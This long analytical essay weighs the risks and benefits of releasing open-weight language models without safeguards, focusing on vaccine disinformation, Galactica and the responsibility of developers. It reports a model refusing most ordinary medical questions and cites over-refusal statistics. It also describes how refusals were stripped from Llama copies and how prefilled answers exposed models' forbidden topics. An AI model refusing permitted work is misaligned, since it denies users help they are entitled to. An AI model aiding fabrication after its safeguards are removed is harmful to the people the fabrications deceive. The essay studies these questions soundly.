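OpenAI's reports on misuse of its closed models show a similar pattern. By October 2025 the company had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks, including scammers and propagandists. Ben Nimmo, one of its investigators, described their use of AI as "new tools to do the same old job", according to KERO 23ABC's *Evolution not revolution*. In early 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). The wider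 effort used thousands of fake accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026), and OpenAI called it "resource-intensive", so it evidently required more than text.

Fieldwork in Taiwan and India also suggests that AI saves people effort more than it gives them new ways to deceive. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) found that AI helped people communicate across languages and avoid detection. The Indian creators in the study often made their use of AI obvious, partly to reduce legal risk.

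But production and distribution are less separate than they were in the original dispute, because models can help with both. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. An open model that writes code could do the same work without anyone noticing.

A campaign may also reach readers indirectly by publishing a large volume of text. Orr Bueno (2026), in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, describes a fake American think tank set up by a marketing firm working for the Israeli government. The think tank published more than 100 reports in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. If this works, a campaign could publish invented vaccine research that hardly anyone reads directly, and parents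 would still come across it when they asked a chatbot about the vaccine.

### Whether the feared misuse has happened

*What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* reports that Yann LeCun defended Galactica in November 2022 partly by saying that, despite all the worries, people had largely not misused language models. This was reasonable given the evidence at the time. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, partly because it feared large-scale disinformation, and had found no evidence of misuse by the final release.

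LeCun's claim no longer holds for political propaganda. DC Weekly began using GPT-3 ten months after he made the claim. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-generated images and video during the 2025–2026 conflict with the United States and Israel, to exaggerate Iran's military strength.

It may still hold for vaccines. The campaigns described here were mainly about subjects such as Ukraine, elections and foreign leaders, not health, and the measles falsehoods that AFP examined came from a misreading of real data. The closest parallel is probably the use of supposed experts. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI banned accounts from Russia that were promoting a self-described "expert community", according to its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

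The lack of documented health campaigns is only weak evidence that there are none. Investigators of influence operations tend to concentrate on states, and might overlook an anti-vaccine group or a supplement seller. OpenAI can look for suspicious requests among its own customers, but Meta can't see what people do with a downloaded copy of Llama. Researchers learned about CopyCop's models largely because the operators published the models' notes and Dougan talked about his methods, and a more careful group would leave fewer clues.

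An operator who loses access to a closed model may also continue with another model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that the groups OpenAI caught typically planned their schemes with ChatGPT and used other models to carry them out. One group of Chinese-language accounts was researching how to automate phishing with DeepSeek.

### New defences

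The mistakes that exposed CopyCop suggest some new defences, since leaked instructions and repeated text are easy to search for. Icard and colleagues found that nearly 10% of the propaganda articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the ordinary press articles. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) warns that small models on ordinary hardware put propaganda within reach of individuals, but adds that the consistency of the invented characters these models play may help detectors recognise them.

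These defences have limits. Operators can check whether their articles would be detected before publishing them. The rewriting test took about 95 hours of processor time for each model, far too much for a platform to run on every post. Such tests also show only whether a machine wrote the text, not whether it is false. Scientists are exploring AI tools that look for misinformation itself, according to Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news*. Open models could contribute to such tools. Platforms can also keep removing fake accounts.

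### An example with invented numbers

The following example shows how much the answer depends on the baseline. All its numbers are illustrative, although the prices roughly follow Musser's.

An anti-vaccine group has $9,000 to spend on social media posts. Each post reaches 50 new people, and one reader in 10,000 skips a vaccination because of it. With a newly released open model, a usable post costs 15 cents, so the group can afford 60,000 posts. These reach 3 million people, 300 of whom skip a vaccination.

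The marginal risk is 300 minus the number of vaccinations that would have been lost anyway. An older open model is 90% as good as the new one, which raises the price of a usable post to 16.7 cents. A closed model is as good as the new open one, but the group has to keep replacing banned accounts, so each post costs 18 cents. Paid writers cost 45 cents a post.

This assumes that more posts always bring more readers. Suppose instead that the group's accounts can reach only 1 million people, and that 20,000 posts are enough to reach them all. The group then puts any money it saves on writing into advertisements, which reach one extra person for each cent. With the new model, 20,000 posts cost $3,000, and the remaining $6,000 buys 600,000 more readers, for a total of 160 lost vaccinations.

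| What the group would otherwise have used | Lost anyway, if posts set the limit | Added by the new model, if posts set the limit | Added by the new model, if distribution sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no campaign) | 0 | 300 | 160 |
| Paid writers | 100 | 200 | 60 |
| Closed model | 250 | 50 | 6 |
| Older open model | 270 | 30 | 3 |

The same release adds 300 lost vaccinations by one calculation and 3 by another. If the group is limited by distribution, the added risk is smaller but doesn't disappear, because the group can spend the money it saves on reaching people. The choice of baseline matters even more than the kind of limit.

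The example assumes that a post has the same effect on each reader whoever wrote it. That would be wrong for a chatbot that argues with parents one at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor thought personalised conversation was probably a bigger threat than cheaply produced text. Paid writers could not hold thousands of conversations at once, so an open model would add much more risk compared with them. It would add less compared with a closed model that would hold the same conversations.

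When Meta released Galactica in November 2022, the alternatives included the open models BLOOM and GPT-J, and OpenAI's closed GPT-3. ChatGPT followed two weeks later, and Marcus judged it about as capable of producing nonsense. Galactica therefore probably added little to the risk of disinformation in ordinary posts about vaccines. It might have added more to the risk from fake scientific papers, but Meta did not test this.

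### When every step looks small

Every developer of an open model except the first can compare its release with an earlier one, and this comparison gives the lowest figures in the table. Critics of marginal risk can object that it makes a long series of releases look harmless when their combined effect is not. Suppose the new model in the example is the last of ten, each of which cut the price of a usable post by 10%. Before the first release, a post cost about 43 cents, only slightly less than paid writers charge. If the number of posts is the limiting factor, each release adds no more than 30 lost vaccinations, but the ten together add about 195.

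Narayanan and Kapoor made this kind of comparison between LLaMA and GPT-J. It was reasonable evidence about LLaMA, but someone could have made much the same argument about GPT-J and the models before it. An open model also stays in the baseline for every later comparison, whereas a closed one drops out when its company shuts it down.

A developer can correctly reply that the small figure is the right one for its own decision, because if the ninth model is already available, withholding the tenth saves 30 vaccinations, not 195. But that figure doesn't help a government, or developers acting together, to decide whether the series should continue. They would have to compare a world with open models to one without them. Kapoor and colleagues say that analysts can use hypothetical baselines like this one as well as the status quo. A developer could report its estimate against several baselines.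 The case for release is much stronger if the added risk is small against all of them than if it is small only against last year's model.

People may also prefer the baseline that suits their interests. Joelle Pineau, then at Meta, and a researcher at Hugging Face helped write the framework, although they did so in a personal capacity. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies selling access to closed models have the opposite interest, in exaggerating how much others would misuse an open one.

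Even a good estimate of marginal risk would not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is incomplete for this purpose because it has no way of weighing the added risk against the added benefits, and doesn't account for what people lose if the developer withholds the model. Andrew Ng noticed in 2022 that no robust framework existed for weighing Galactica's benefits against its harms. The example likewise counts the vaccinations lost to the group's posts, but not any gained by a clinic that uses the same model to answer parents' questions. Kapoor and colleagues' framework also covers only risks that somebody has already thought of.

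## What is gained by openness and by leaving safeguards out

Even if a release adds risk, a developer can defend it by pointing to the good it does. The benefits of publishing weights are separate from any benefits of leaving safeguards out, just as Meta's two decisions about Galactica were separate. Most defences of open release mention only the benefits of publishing weights.

### What open weights make possible

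Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model in ways its developer may not have planned or welcomed. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects that models refuse to discuss. They wrote the first words of the model's answer so that it would continue by naming such subjects. On Tulu 3, a small model whose safety training data are public, this method recovered 31 of 36 forbidden topics within 1,000 prompts. They then compared Meta's Llama 3.3 with two models built from it, one by DeepSeek and one by Perplexity. DeepSeek's version refused very different subjects from Llama. Perplexity's version seemed free of political censorship, but a compressed copy of it refused in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

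Rager and colleagues could also use their method on Claude Haiku, a closed model, because Anthropic let customers write the start of an answer. But researchers can study a closed model only in the ways its company allows. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, found that what was then Anthropic's most capable public model refused many ordinary medical questions. They couldn't tell why, because they could only send questions and read the replies. With the weights, they could have tested whether the refusals came from the model itself or from a filter around it.

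Open weights also let researchers repeat each other's experiments. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can rerun work that relied on them. In *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2025) tested vaccination policies in a simulated society, using both open and closed models. A language model played 100 people with different backgrounds. Each simulated week, every character received news and other characters' posts, then rated its willingness to get vaccinated from 1 to 4. With the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the simulation ranked six policies in roughly the same order as 18 university researchers (a correlation of 0.73, just short of the usual threshold for significance). Other teams can download the same Llama model to check this result, but they can repeat the runs with the closed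 GPT-4o mini only while OpenAI offers it.

A hospital with its own copy of a model can fine-tune it on discharge letters without sending them outside the hospital. Some companies let customers of closed models keep their data out of training, but Kapoor and colleagues note that it isn't always clear how these companies store and share the data. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a local copy also works where the internet connection is unreliable.

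Fine-tuning can also help speakers of languages that large companies neglect. *HealMed* (2026) reports how often four closed models refused to answer medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none of the 400 questions in English or German, but six in Swahili and eight in Zulu. Differences in quality may matter more than these few refusals. Reis and colleagues describe an earlier study in which ChatGPT's vaccination information differed in quality between English and Spanish. A local health service that has the weights and suitable texts can try to narrow these gaps without waiting for the developer.

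Finally, open weights spread control. Only the developer of a closed model decides what behaviour is acceptable, whereas anyone who has the weights of an open model can decide differently, as DeepSeek and Perplexity did with Llama. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) doubt that this spreads power very far, because few organisations can afford to train the most capable models. A company that gives its model away can also build other people's improvements into its products and hire people who already know its tools.

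### What weights alone do not provide

If a model repeats a false claim about a vaccine, a researcher with the weights can measure how consistently it does so, but needs the training text to trace where the claim came from. Researchers can also check whether the training text included the questions used to test the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recreate a model from scratch without its training data and code. Rager and colleagues could check their method against Tulu 3 only because its developer had published the safety training data as well as the weights.

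It's also hard to say how large the benefits are. Özcan and colleagues found little research on what open-weight models contribute to the economy or society, and inferred the models' value partly from studies of open-source software. Benefits, like risks, also have to be measured against those of existing models. A developer who argues that a release adds little risk because similar models are already available has to accept that it may add little benefit for the same reason. Meta could argue that Galactica added some benefit over BLOOM and GPT-J, since it was trained specifically for scientific work.

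Tse and colleagues consider the benefits of openness substantial but say they aren't enough to decide whether a particular model should be released. Those benefits are even less help in deciding whether to leave out safeguards, because an open model can provide all of them and still refuse to invent vaccine studies.

### Base models for research

To defend leaving safeguards out, a developer has to name a benefit that only a model released without them provides. This is difficult for a developer who also argues that safeguards are useless because anyone can remove them. If a propagandist can remove a model's refusals for a few dollars, so can a researcher with a good reason. Hou and colleagues tested a copy of Llama 3 already altered to stop it refusing, and it agreed with the experts no better than ordinary Llama 3 did (correlations of 0.28 and 0.33, neither distinguishable from chance).

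But removing refusals doesn't turn an assistant back into a base model, and base models have research uses of their own. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three open-weight base models with the assistants that developers had made from them. Each model answered 59 economic questions from an American survey as if it were a member of the public. The researchers then measured how far the spread of its answers was from the real one:

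*distance* = ½ × the sum of |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

Here *pᵢ* is the share of people who chose answer *i*, and *qᵢ* is the model's share. Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four answers, and the model gives each answer 25% of the time. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, so the distance is 20%, and a fifth of the model's answers would have to change to match the public's.

The base models averaged distances of 25% to 27%, and the assistants 37% to 46%. The assistants' answers were much more alike than the base models', and made the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans look about twice as large as they were. However, assuming an even split gives a distance of 27%, so by this measure the base models were hardly better than no model. They did clearly better on a second measure, which gives some credit for answers close to the right one on the scale.

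The assistants generally did better when the researchers asked them to estimate the public's split directly. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers used only in this test, came within 14%. A health agency that wants to know what share of parents would decline a vaccine might therefore do best to ask an ordinary assistant. If it wants to try out a leaflet on simulated parents with varied objections, a base model may be more useful. *SimBench* (2025) similarly reports that base models tend to be more accurate on questions that divide people, and instruction-trained models on questions where most people agree.

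This is probably the best argument for publishing a model without refusals, but it is only partly about refusals. Grief-Albert and colleagues don't know which stage of training narrowed the assistants' answers, and it may not have been the safety training. Refusals have certainly obstructed survey research, though. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the smallest Llama 2 assistant refused 51% of opinion questions, while the largest refused fewer than 10%.

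The argument also fits Galactica poorly. A model trained mostly on scientific papers would presumably have made a poor stand-in for the public.

### Material for detectors and public health replies

Safeguards could also hinder researchers who need false texts to train detectors, though in practice researchers have been able to generate plenty with ordinary models. In *VaxGuard*, Ahmad, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 60,000 short texts about vaccines against Covid-19, HPV and influenza, half of them misinformation. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three open-weight models each write in four roles, including a fearmonger and a religious conspiracy theorist. One false text claims that New York hospitals reported an alarming rise in miscarriages after Covid-19 vaccination.

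Another team did lose some material to refusals. *From Generation to Detection* (2025) describes a set of 28,955 machine-made items of health information. The researchers produced them in two stages to avoid triggering the models' safeguards, but some models still refused or returned blank images. Because the researchers kept only items that all five models had produced, a single refusal removed five items. The set may therefore lack the kinds of falsehood that models refuse most often, and a detector trained on it could be worse at spotting them.

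Persuasion researchers have also mostly been able to use ordinary models. Costello and colleagues used a model without its safeguards in only one of their four experiments on conspiracy theories. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025) reports that models readily took on the views of conspiracy believers without refusing.

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 fictional characters and used another model to score how well each performance fitted the character. Average scores fell from 3.21 for the most virtuous characters to 2.62 for villains, and the models had particular trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters. Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training. If they are right, a health agency that wants to rehearse against a convincing anti-vaccine campaigner might get one who is crude and angry when a real campaigner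 would be subtle.

A model without safeguards offers no obvious advantage in writing the replies themselves. The three ordinary chatbots that Reis and colleagues tested refuted every vaccine myth put to them. Their main weakness was writing at a level suited to college students or graduates, and removing safeguards would not fix that.

These studies needed few unguarded models largely because the safeguards were weak. Ahmad and colleagues got their 30,000 false texts much as a propagandist would. Reliable refusals would make the propagandist's work harder, but they would also give researchers a better reason to want a model without them. Costello and colleagues have already met this problem on a small scale, when GPT-5.2 argued against most of the conspiracy theories they had instructed it to promote.

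### Refusals of legitimate questions

Vaccines have rare side effects, and parents and doctors need to be able to ask about them. A developer could leave safeguards out for fear that they would block such questions.

Recent evidence from Okonkwo and colleagues shows that a model can refuse far too much. Claude Fable 5 refused 17% of questions from a medical licensing exam, 20% of questions about the findings of published studies, and 99.4% of 1,122 requests to diagnose a rare disease from a patient's symptoms. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none of these. When the researchers removed the instruction to act as a specialist's assistant, Fable 5 still refused 91% of the rare-disease requests it had refused before.

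But a safeguard against disinformation probably did not cause these refusals. Anthropic describes a filter on biology and chemistry that is meant to keep malicious actors from getting help with tasks such as designing pathogens. Every refused rare-disease request returned empty text, which is what a separate filter would produce. Okonkwo and colleagues could not confirm that this filter was responsible. If it was, people who downloaded the model's weights would not have had the problem anyway.

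In other medical tests, refusals were rare. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reports that only two of 20 models refused any of its 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, many of them about psychiatric medication, and Fable 5 refused three. In *HealMed*, even GPT-4o refused only 0.44% of questions overall. These tests didn't concentrate on vaccine side effects, so they give only a rough idea of how often a model would refuse a worried parent.

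Researchers disagree about whether stricter models necessarily refuse more harmless requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a study of 32 models that found a correlation of 0.89 between a model's safety score and how often it refused such requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no such relationship among 72 models giving commands to a care robot. The two studies set very different tasks, which may explain the difference.

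Better training can apparently reduce wrongful refusals. *BioTIER* (2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning on examples with structured reasoning did so without making models less safe. Results for two small open-weight models also suggest that a model can be strict about falsehoods without being as strict about everything else. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama 3 8B refused 4.2% of the harmless prompts on one test, such as how to "kill" a computer process, while Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.4%. Yet in a separate study, Qwen refused to write Covid-19 misinformation more often than a slightly later Llama did.

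Excessive refusal is a better reason to design safeguards carefully than to leave them out. A model trained only to refuse requests for invented studies and quotations need not refuse a question about a vaccine's real side effects.

### No single company deciding

A developer might also leave safeguards out because it doesn't want to decide what users may argue. The refusals that Rager and colleagues found show that this concern is reasonable. Open weights already partly address it, because users who dislike a developer's refusals can remove them or use somebody else's version. Leaving the refusals out therefore mainly helps people who can't alter the model, such as those who use it through a hosting site. It may also save work for people who can alter it, since unwanted refusals can resurface after removal, as they did in the compressed copy of Perplexity's model. Aiming safeguards at fabrication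 would also ease the concern.

### Vetted access and its price

A developer could publish a version that refuses to write scientific disinformation, and give the base model only to researchers it has vetted. Seger and colleagues describe two ways to give researchers this access. In a gated download, approved people receive the files and run the model on their own machines. With a research interface, the model stays on the developer's computers, but researchers can inspect and alter it more freely than ordinary customers can.

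A gated download gives approved researchers nearly all the benefits of open weights, including private use of patient data. But the weights can leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did. Seger and colleagues suggest putting a unique fingerprint in each copy, which could identify who leaked it but would not undo the leak. A research interface makes the model harder to leak and lets the developer watch for misuse. It would be enough for someone who only needs false texts to train a detector, or answers from simulated parents. It is less suitable for a hospital, which would have to send its records to the developer and could still lose access if the developer retired the model.

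The main objection to vetting is that it favours established institutions. Seger and colleagues, who support restricting some models, accept that a developer with too many applications may favour people it knows or those whose work suits its commercial interests. They also warn of "independence by permissions", where researchers work independently but can study only what the developer's access allows.

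Vetting could block research like some of the work described here. Can Rager, first author on the study of forbidden topics, had no institutional affiliation, and DeepSeek would have had little reason to approve a project that catalogued its model's political refusals. Shawn Oakley, who got ChatGPT to invent a vaccine study, was also an independent researcher. Seger and colleagues propose that a body representing several interests, instead of the developer, should decide who gets access. That would reduce the conflict of interest, but applicants without the backing of a university or company might still struggle to show they were trustworthy.

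This is a serious objection to replacing open weights with vetting. It is less serious if the developer also publishes a version that refuses, because rejected applicants can still examine that version, fine-tune it and remove its refusals. They lose only what the base model would have added. But propagandists can also remove the refusals, so the arrangement mainly hinders casual users and people who rely on hosted copies.

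## Whether misuse by others excuses the developer

When an anti-vaccine group uses an open-weight model to invent a study, the developer hasn't written the lie, posted it or asked anyone to believe it. A developer can therefore accept that its release adds some risk and still blame the group for any harm. LeCun's comparison of Galactica with kitchen knives suggests this excuse. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports a similar one from a survey of 23 researchers who work on systems that write text. Asked about harmful uses, one researcher called the question ridiculous, since people with enough imagination could also find harmful uses for "matches, a hammer, a kitchen sink".

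Van Miltenburg agrees that people can misuse anything, but replies that society pays academics to acquire and share knowledge, so they should ask how their work affects society. That is a good reason to think about misuse beforehand, but it doesn't settle who is to blame when misuse happens.

### The excuse as an argument

Set out in steps, the excuse runs as follows:

1. The harm comes about through the free and informed act of somebody other than the developer.
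2. Whoever freely and knowingly does harm is responsible for it.
3. If that person is responsible, nobody who acted earlier is.
4. So the developer isn't responsible.

Few people would deny that propagandists are responsible for their propaganda. People disagree about whether those who misuse a model always act freely and knowingly, and whether their responsibility leaves none for anyone else, including the developer.

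A campaigner who asks for a fake trial report knows that it is fake and wants people to believe it. If a parent believes the report and cancels a vaccination appointment, a child who had no say in the decision may catch measles. Nobody forced the parent to cancel, but the parent relied on false information. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005) that when one person deceives another into acting, we naturally say that the deceiver caused the act. The parent's decision therefore doesn't relieve the campaigner of blame, and it can hardly relieve the developer. When another respondent told van Miltenburg that nobody has to use AI, van Miltenburg answered that other people's use still affects those who abstain.

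Sometimes a model produces a falsehood that nobody chose. A parent who sincerely distrusts vaccines may ask it for evidence and get an invented study. The developer can't blame misuse in such a case, because no user freely and knowingly did wrong. Much of the embarrassing output from Galactica's demo was of this kind, so Meta would have needed a different defence for it.

### Whether a free act cuts off earlier ones

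Honoré and his colleague H.L.A. Hart developed the best-known account of how a later act by one person can relieve another of responsibility. They started from the practical problem that almost any event has countless earlier conditions, and responsibility can't extend to all of them. If a doctor carelessly fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive and the resulting child grows up to commit a murder, nobody holds the doctor responsible for the victim's death, even though it wouldn't have happened without the doctor's carelessness.

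Hart and Honoré argue that a later event breaks the causal link if it is abnormal or a deliberate act designed to bring about the outcome. In an example from Honoré's encyclopedia entry, someone wrongfully blocks a footpath, so a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal and falls in. The person who blocked the path caused the injury. But if a passer-by deliberately throws the walker into the canal, we would naturally attribute the injury to the passer-by. On this account, a campaigner who uses a downloaded model to frighten parents away from a vaccine is like the passer-by, and the developer is like the person who blocked the path.

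The account protects the developer less well when the misuser has some other aim. A supplement seller who fills a website with false claims about vaccines wants sales and may not care whether any child misses a vaccination, so the act isn't designed to bring about that outcome. It also isn't especially abnormal for a seller to use a text generator to write misleading copy.

Critics of Hart and Honoré also doubt that the test can decide contested cases. In Honoré's example, a careless motorist injures a pedestrian, and a hospital then treats the injury wrongly. Hart and Honoré would ask whether the treatment was abnormal enough to break the link. The critics would rather ask directly whether the hospital alone should bear the risk of bad treatment. They add that the best explanation of an event needn't determine who should answer for it. The campaigner's malice may best explain a fake study,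 for instance, but a developer could still rightly bear some of the risk that people will fake studies with its model.

The excuse faces a bigger difficulty, which is that Hart and Honoré's test concerns only who caused the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can also be responsible for advising, encouraging, helping or permitting someone to do harm, or for giving them the opportunity. These relations resemble causing but are often weaker. Someone who lends a burglar a ladder, knowing what it is for, does wrong even though they don't commit the burglary. Similarly, even if the campaigner's free choice shows that the developer didn't cause the harm, the developer may still have done wrong by supplying the model.

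Honoré defends the limit on causal responsibility partly by arguing that if everyone whose help made a student's exam result possible had an equal claim to it, the result would no longer be specially the student's. That is a good reason to give the student most of the credit, but parents and teachers usually get some too. Defenders of open models also claim some credit for what other people do when they count a hospital's private use of a model, or a researcher's discovery of its forbidden topics, in favour of releasing the weights. If other people's free choices relieve the developer of responsibility for harm, they should also deny it credit for these benefits.

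If a developer treats the benefits of other people's use as reasons to release the model, then the foreseeable harms are reasons not to, even if the developer claims no credit for the benefits. Before a release, it has to predict what people will do with the model, even though they will act freely. Their choice to misuse it might reduce the developer's blame afterwards. But even if it removed that blame entirely, it wouldn't justify a release that the developer expected to do more harm than good.

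### Sharing blame without dividing it

The excuse appeals partly because blame can seem like a fixed amount, so that the more the propagandist bears, the less is left for the developer. Compensation does work this way. If one wrongdoer pays all of a $1 million loss, the victim can claim nothing from the other.

One person's blame, however, doesn't shrink because someone else is also to blame. Honoré gives the example of two hunters who independently fire at the same moment and kill someone. Each is responsible for the whole death, not half of it. The same holds when people do different things wrong. If a museum guard forgets to lock a door and a thief walks in and takes a painting, neither one's fault reduces the other's. Similarly, we could blame a propagandist for deceiving parents and a developer for publishing a model without considering such deception, though the propagandist would normally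 deserve much more blame.

Philosophers disagree about how closely someone must be involved in a wrong to be complicit in it. Christopher Kutz, in a 2000 book, holds that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally take part in it, however little difference their part makes. Galactica's developers didn't intend to take part in anyone's propaganda, so this principle doesn't apply to them. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argued more broadly in 2013 that someone can be complicit by knowingly contributing to a wrong, even without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. On their view, the helper's blame depends on factors such as how bad the wrong is, how much the help matters and what the helper knows.

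The broader view seems right about a shopkeeper who sells petrol to a customer who has just announced a plan to burn down a clinic, even if the shopkeeper only wants the money. But the shopkeeper knows which customer is dangerous, whereas the developer of an open-weight model knows at most that a few of its thousands of downloaders are probably propagandists. It would therefore be hard to call the developer an accomplice in any particular campaign. If the developer has done wrong, the wrong is more like the museum guard's failure to take reasonable care.

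### The argument from foreseeable misuse

Critics can turn that thought into an argument against the developer:

1. The developer could foresee that people would use the model to produce scientific disinformation.
2. It supplied them with the means.
3. It could have taken a cheap precaution.
4. It didn't take it.
5. So it shares responsibility for the harm that followed.

There is good evidence that Meta could have foreseen such misuse. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 language researchers and practitioners between April and June 2022, a few months before the Galactica release, about "dual use", which it defines as the malicious reuse of technology developed without harmful intent. Respondents frequently named manipulation, including disinformation, as a harmful use of the tasks they worked on. They rated text generation 3.8 out of 5 for vulnerability to misuse.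 LeCun could still say in November 2022 that people had largely not misused language models, but his claim was about how often misuse had happened, and researchers in the field already knew what kind to expect. Developers today also know about CopyCop, the Russian network that very likely ran versions of Llama.

A developer can't foresee which group will misuse its model, or which vaccine it will attack. Honoré reports that theorists disagree about whether a person must be able to foresee the particular harm or only its type. Requiring foresight of the particular harm would excuse nearly every careless supplier, including a pharmacist who leaves poison within reach of the public, so requiring foresight only of the type seems better.

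It is harder to say whether the developer supplied the means, because a propagandist usually has other means available. Lawyers often test for a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. By that test, a model that a group could easily have replaced didn't cause the harm, but the test gives odd results when a substitute is available. If someone is given a lethal dose of poison and an attacker fatally wounds them before it works, we treat the wound as the cause of death, though the poison would have killed them anyway. Likewise, the model a group actually used is part of how the harm came about, even if an older model would have worked. Having a substitute doesn't mean that the developer supplied nothing, but it reduces the difference the release made, which matters a great deal to whether releasing the model was a bad decision.

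Critics would have more trouble connecting the model to a particular missed vaccination. Honoré points out that people usually have many reasons for a decision, and that we often can't tell whether they would have decided differently without one of them. A parent who reads a fake study may already distrust drug companies and have a friend who refuses vaccines. This makes it hard to blame a developer for any one child's illness, but it doesn't weaken the claim that the developer was careless.

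### Whether the precaution would have mattered

Meta could have cheaply trained Galactica to refuse requests for fake studies, but the argument holds only if refusals would also have reduced misuse. They would probably have stopped some casual users and some people on hosting sites, but not a funded campaign.

CopyCop probably used versions of Llama 3 from which somebody else had removed Meta's refusals, so nobody can blame Meta for that campaign for leaving refusals out. A critic would have to argue that Meta should have kept the weights private, a precaution with much greater drawbacks because it would also deprive hospitals and researchers of the model. The argument from foreseeable misuse is therefore strongest against a developer whose model helps casual users, who each do less harm than a campaign.

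Many lawyers hold that people who break a safety rule are responsible only for the kind of harm the rule was meant to prevent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule requiring a fence around machinery to protect workers' bodies. A worker who suffers psychological harm from the noise can't base a claim on the missing fence, even if a fence would have muffled the noise. By the same reasoning, a developer that left out a safeguard against fabrication could be blamed for invented studies, but not for a campaign that relied on misleading selections from real ones.

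Another way to assign responsibility, which Honoré attributes to the legal theorist Richard Posner, is to place it on whoever could have avoided the loss most cheaply. That is the propagandist, who could avoid it by not lying, but won't. Among everyone else, the best candidate depends on the part of the problem. A developer can train a model once not to fabricate citations, and every unaltered copy will have the same training. A social media platform is better placed to limit the spread of a false post, because it can do so no matter which model, if any, wrote it. This approach supports giving developers some responsibility, but not for everything that happens after a download.

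Making blame proportional to the total harm would also be unfair. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that a moment's carelessness can leave someone liable for massive losses. A developer that skips a week of misuse testing may be no more careless when a million people download its model than when a hundred do. Still, a developer that expects a million downloads has more reason to test.

### A press, a textbook, a gun, a virus and a model

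People often compare language models with more familiar things that others can misuse. These comparisons are most useful when only one feature changes at a time. The table gives two versions of each of five cases in which a supplier provides something that somebody else uses to do harm. In each case, the supplier seems more to blame in the second version.

| Supplier | Less blame | More blame | What differs |
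|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of printing presses | Sells to an ordinary customer | Sells to a customer who has announced a plan to print fake medical leaflets | Foreseeability |
| Author of a chemistry textbook | Explains why some compounds explode | Gives tested instructions for a bomb | Specificity |
| Gun seller | Has no way to check the buyer | Skips a quick check that would have shown a violent record | Ability to prevent |
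| Geneticist | Publishes the sequence of a virus that causes mild colds | Publishes the sequence of a virus that could kill millions | Severity |
| Developer of a science model | Presents it as an experimental text generator | Presents it as an authority on science | Advertising |

The fact that misuse is foreseeable does little by itself to show that a developer is to blame. Every maker of printing presses can foresee that some customers will print lies, and nobody blames them for that. A press maker becomes blameworthy only after learning something about a particular customer. The developer of an open-weight model normally learns nothing about the people who download it, so if the two cases were otherwise alike, the developer would be as innocent as the ordinary press maker.

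A developer can train a language model to refuse to take part in a fraud, which nobody can do with a press or a hammer. Of the five factors, this ability to prevent misuse is the biggest difference between a language model and the kitchen sink in van Miltenburg's survey. It also makes the gun seller a better comparison than the press maker, though an imperfect one, because a thorough check can keep a gun from a dangerous buyer more reliably than refusals can keep a model from being used in a disinformation campaign.

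The developer of an open-weight model can't stop misuse after the release, but this is a poor excuse because the developer chose to give up control, much like a driver who disconnects the brakes and then pleads that the car wouldn't stop. The developer may have had good reasons for that choice, such as the benefits to hospitals and independent researchers, but those reasons have to justify the release.

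Specificity mostly favours the developer. A model uses the same ability to write a fake vaccine study as to summarise a real one, so a general model is more like a book that explains explosions than one with instructions for a bomb. Someone who fine-tuned a model on anti-vaccine articles and published it would be in a much worse position. But the comparison with a book is too generous to the developer in another respect. Shevlane argues in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that AI researchers share their models as if they were scientific knowledge, like a description of an experiment, although models are more like machines that onlookers can repurpose and use. A textbook's reader still has to do the chemistry, whereas Galactica wrote a paper in praise of eating crushed glass when a visitor asked for one.

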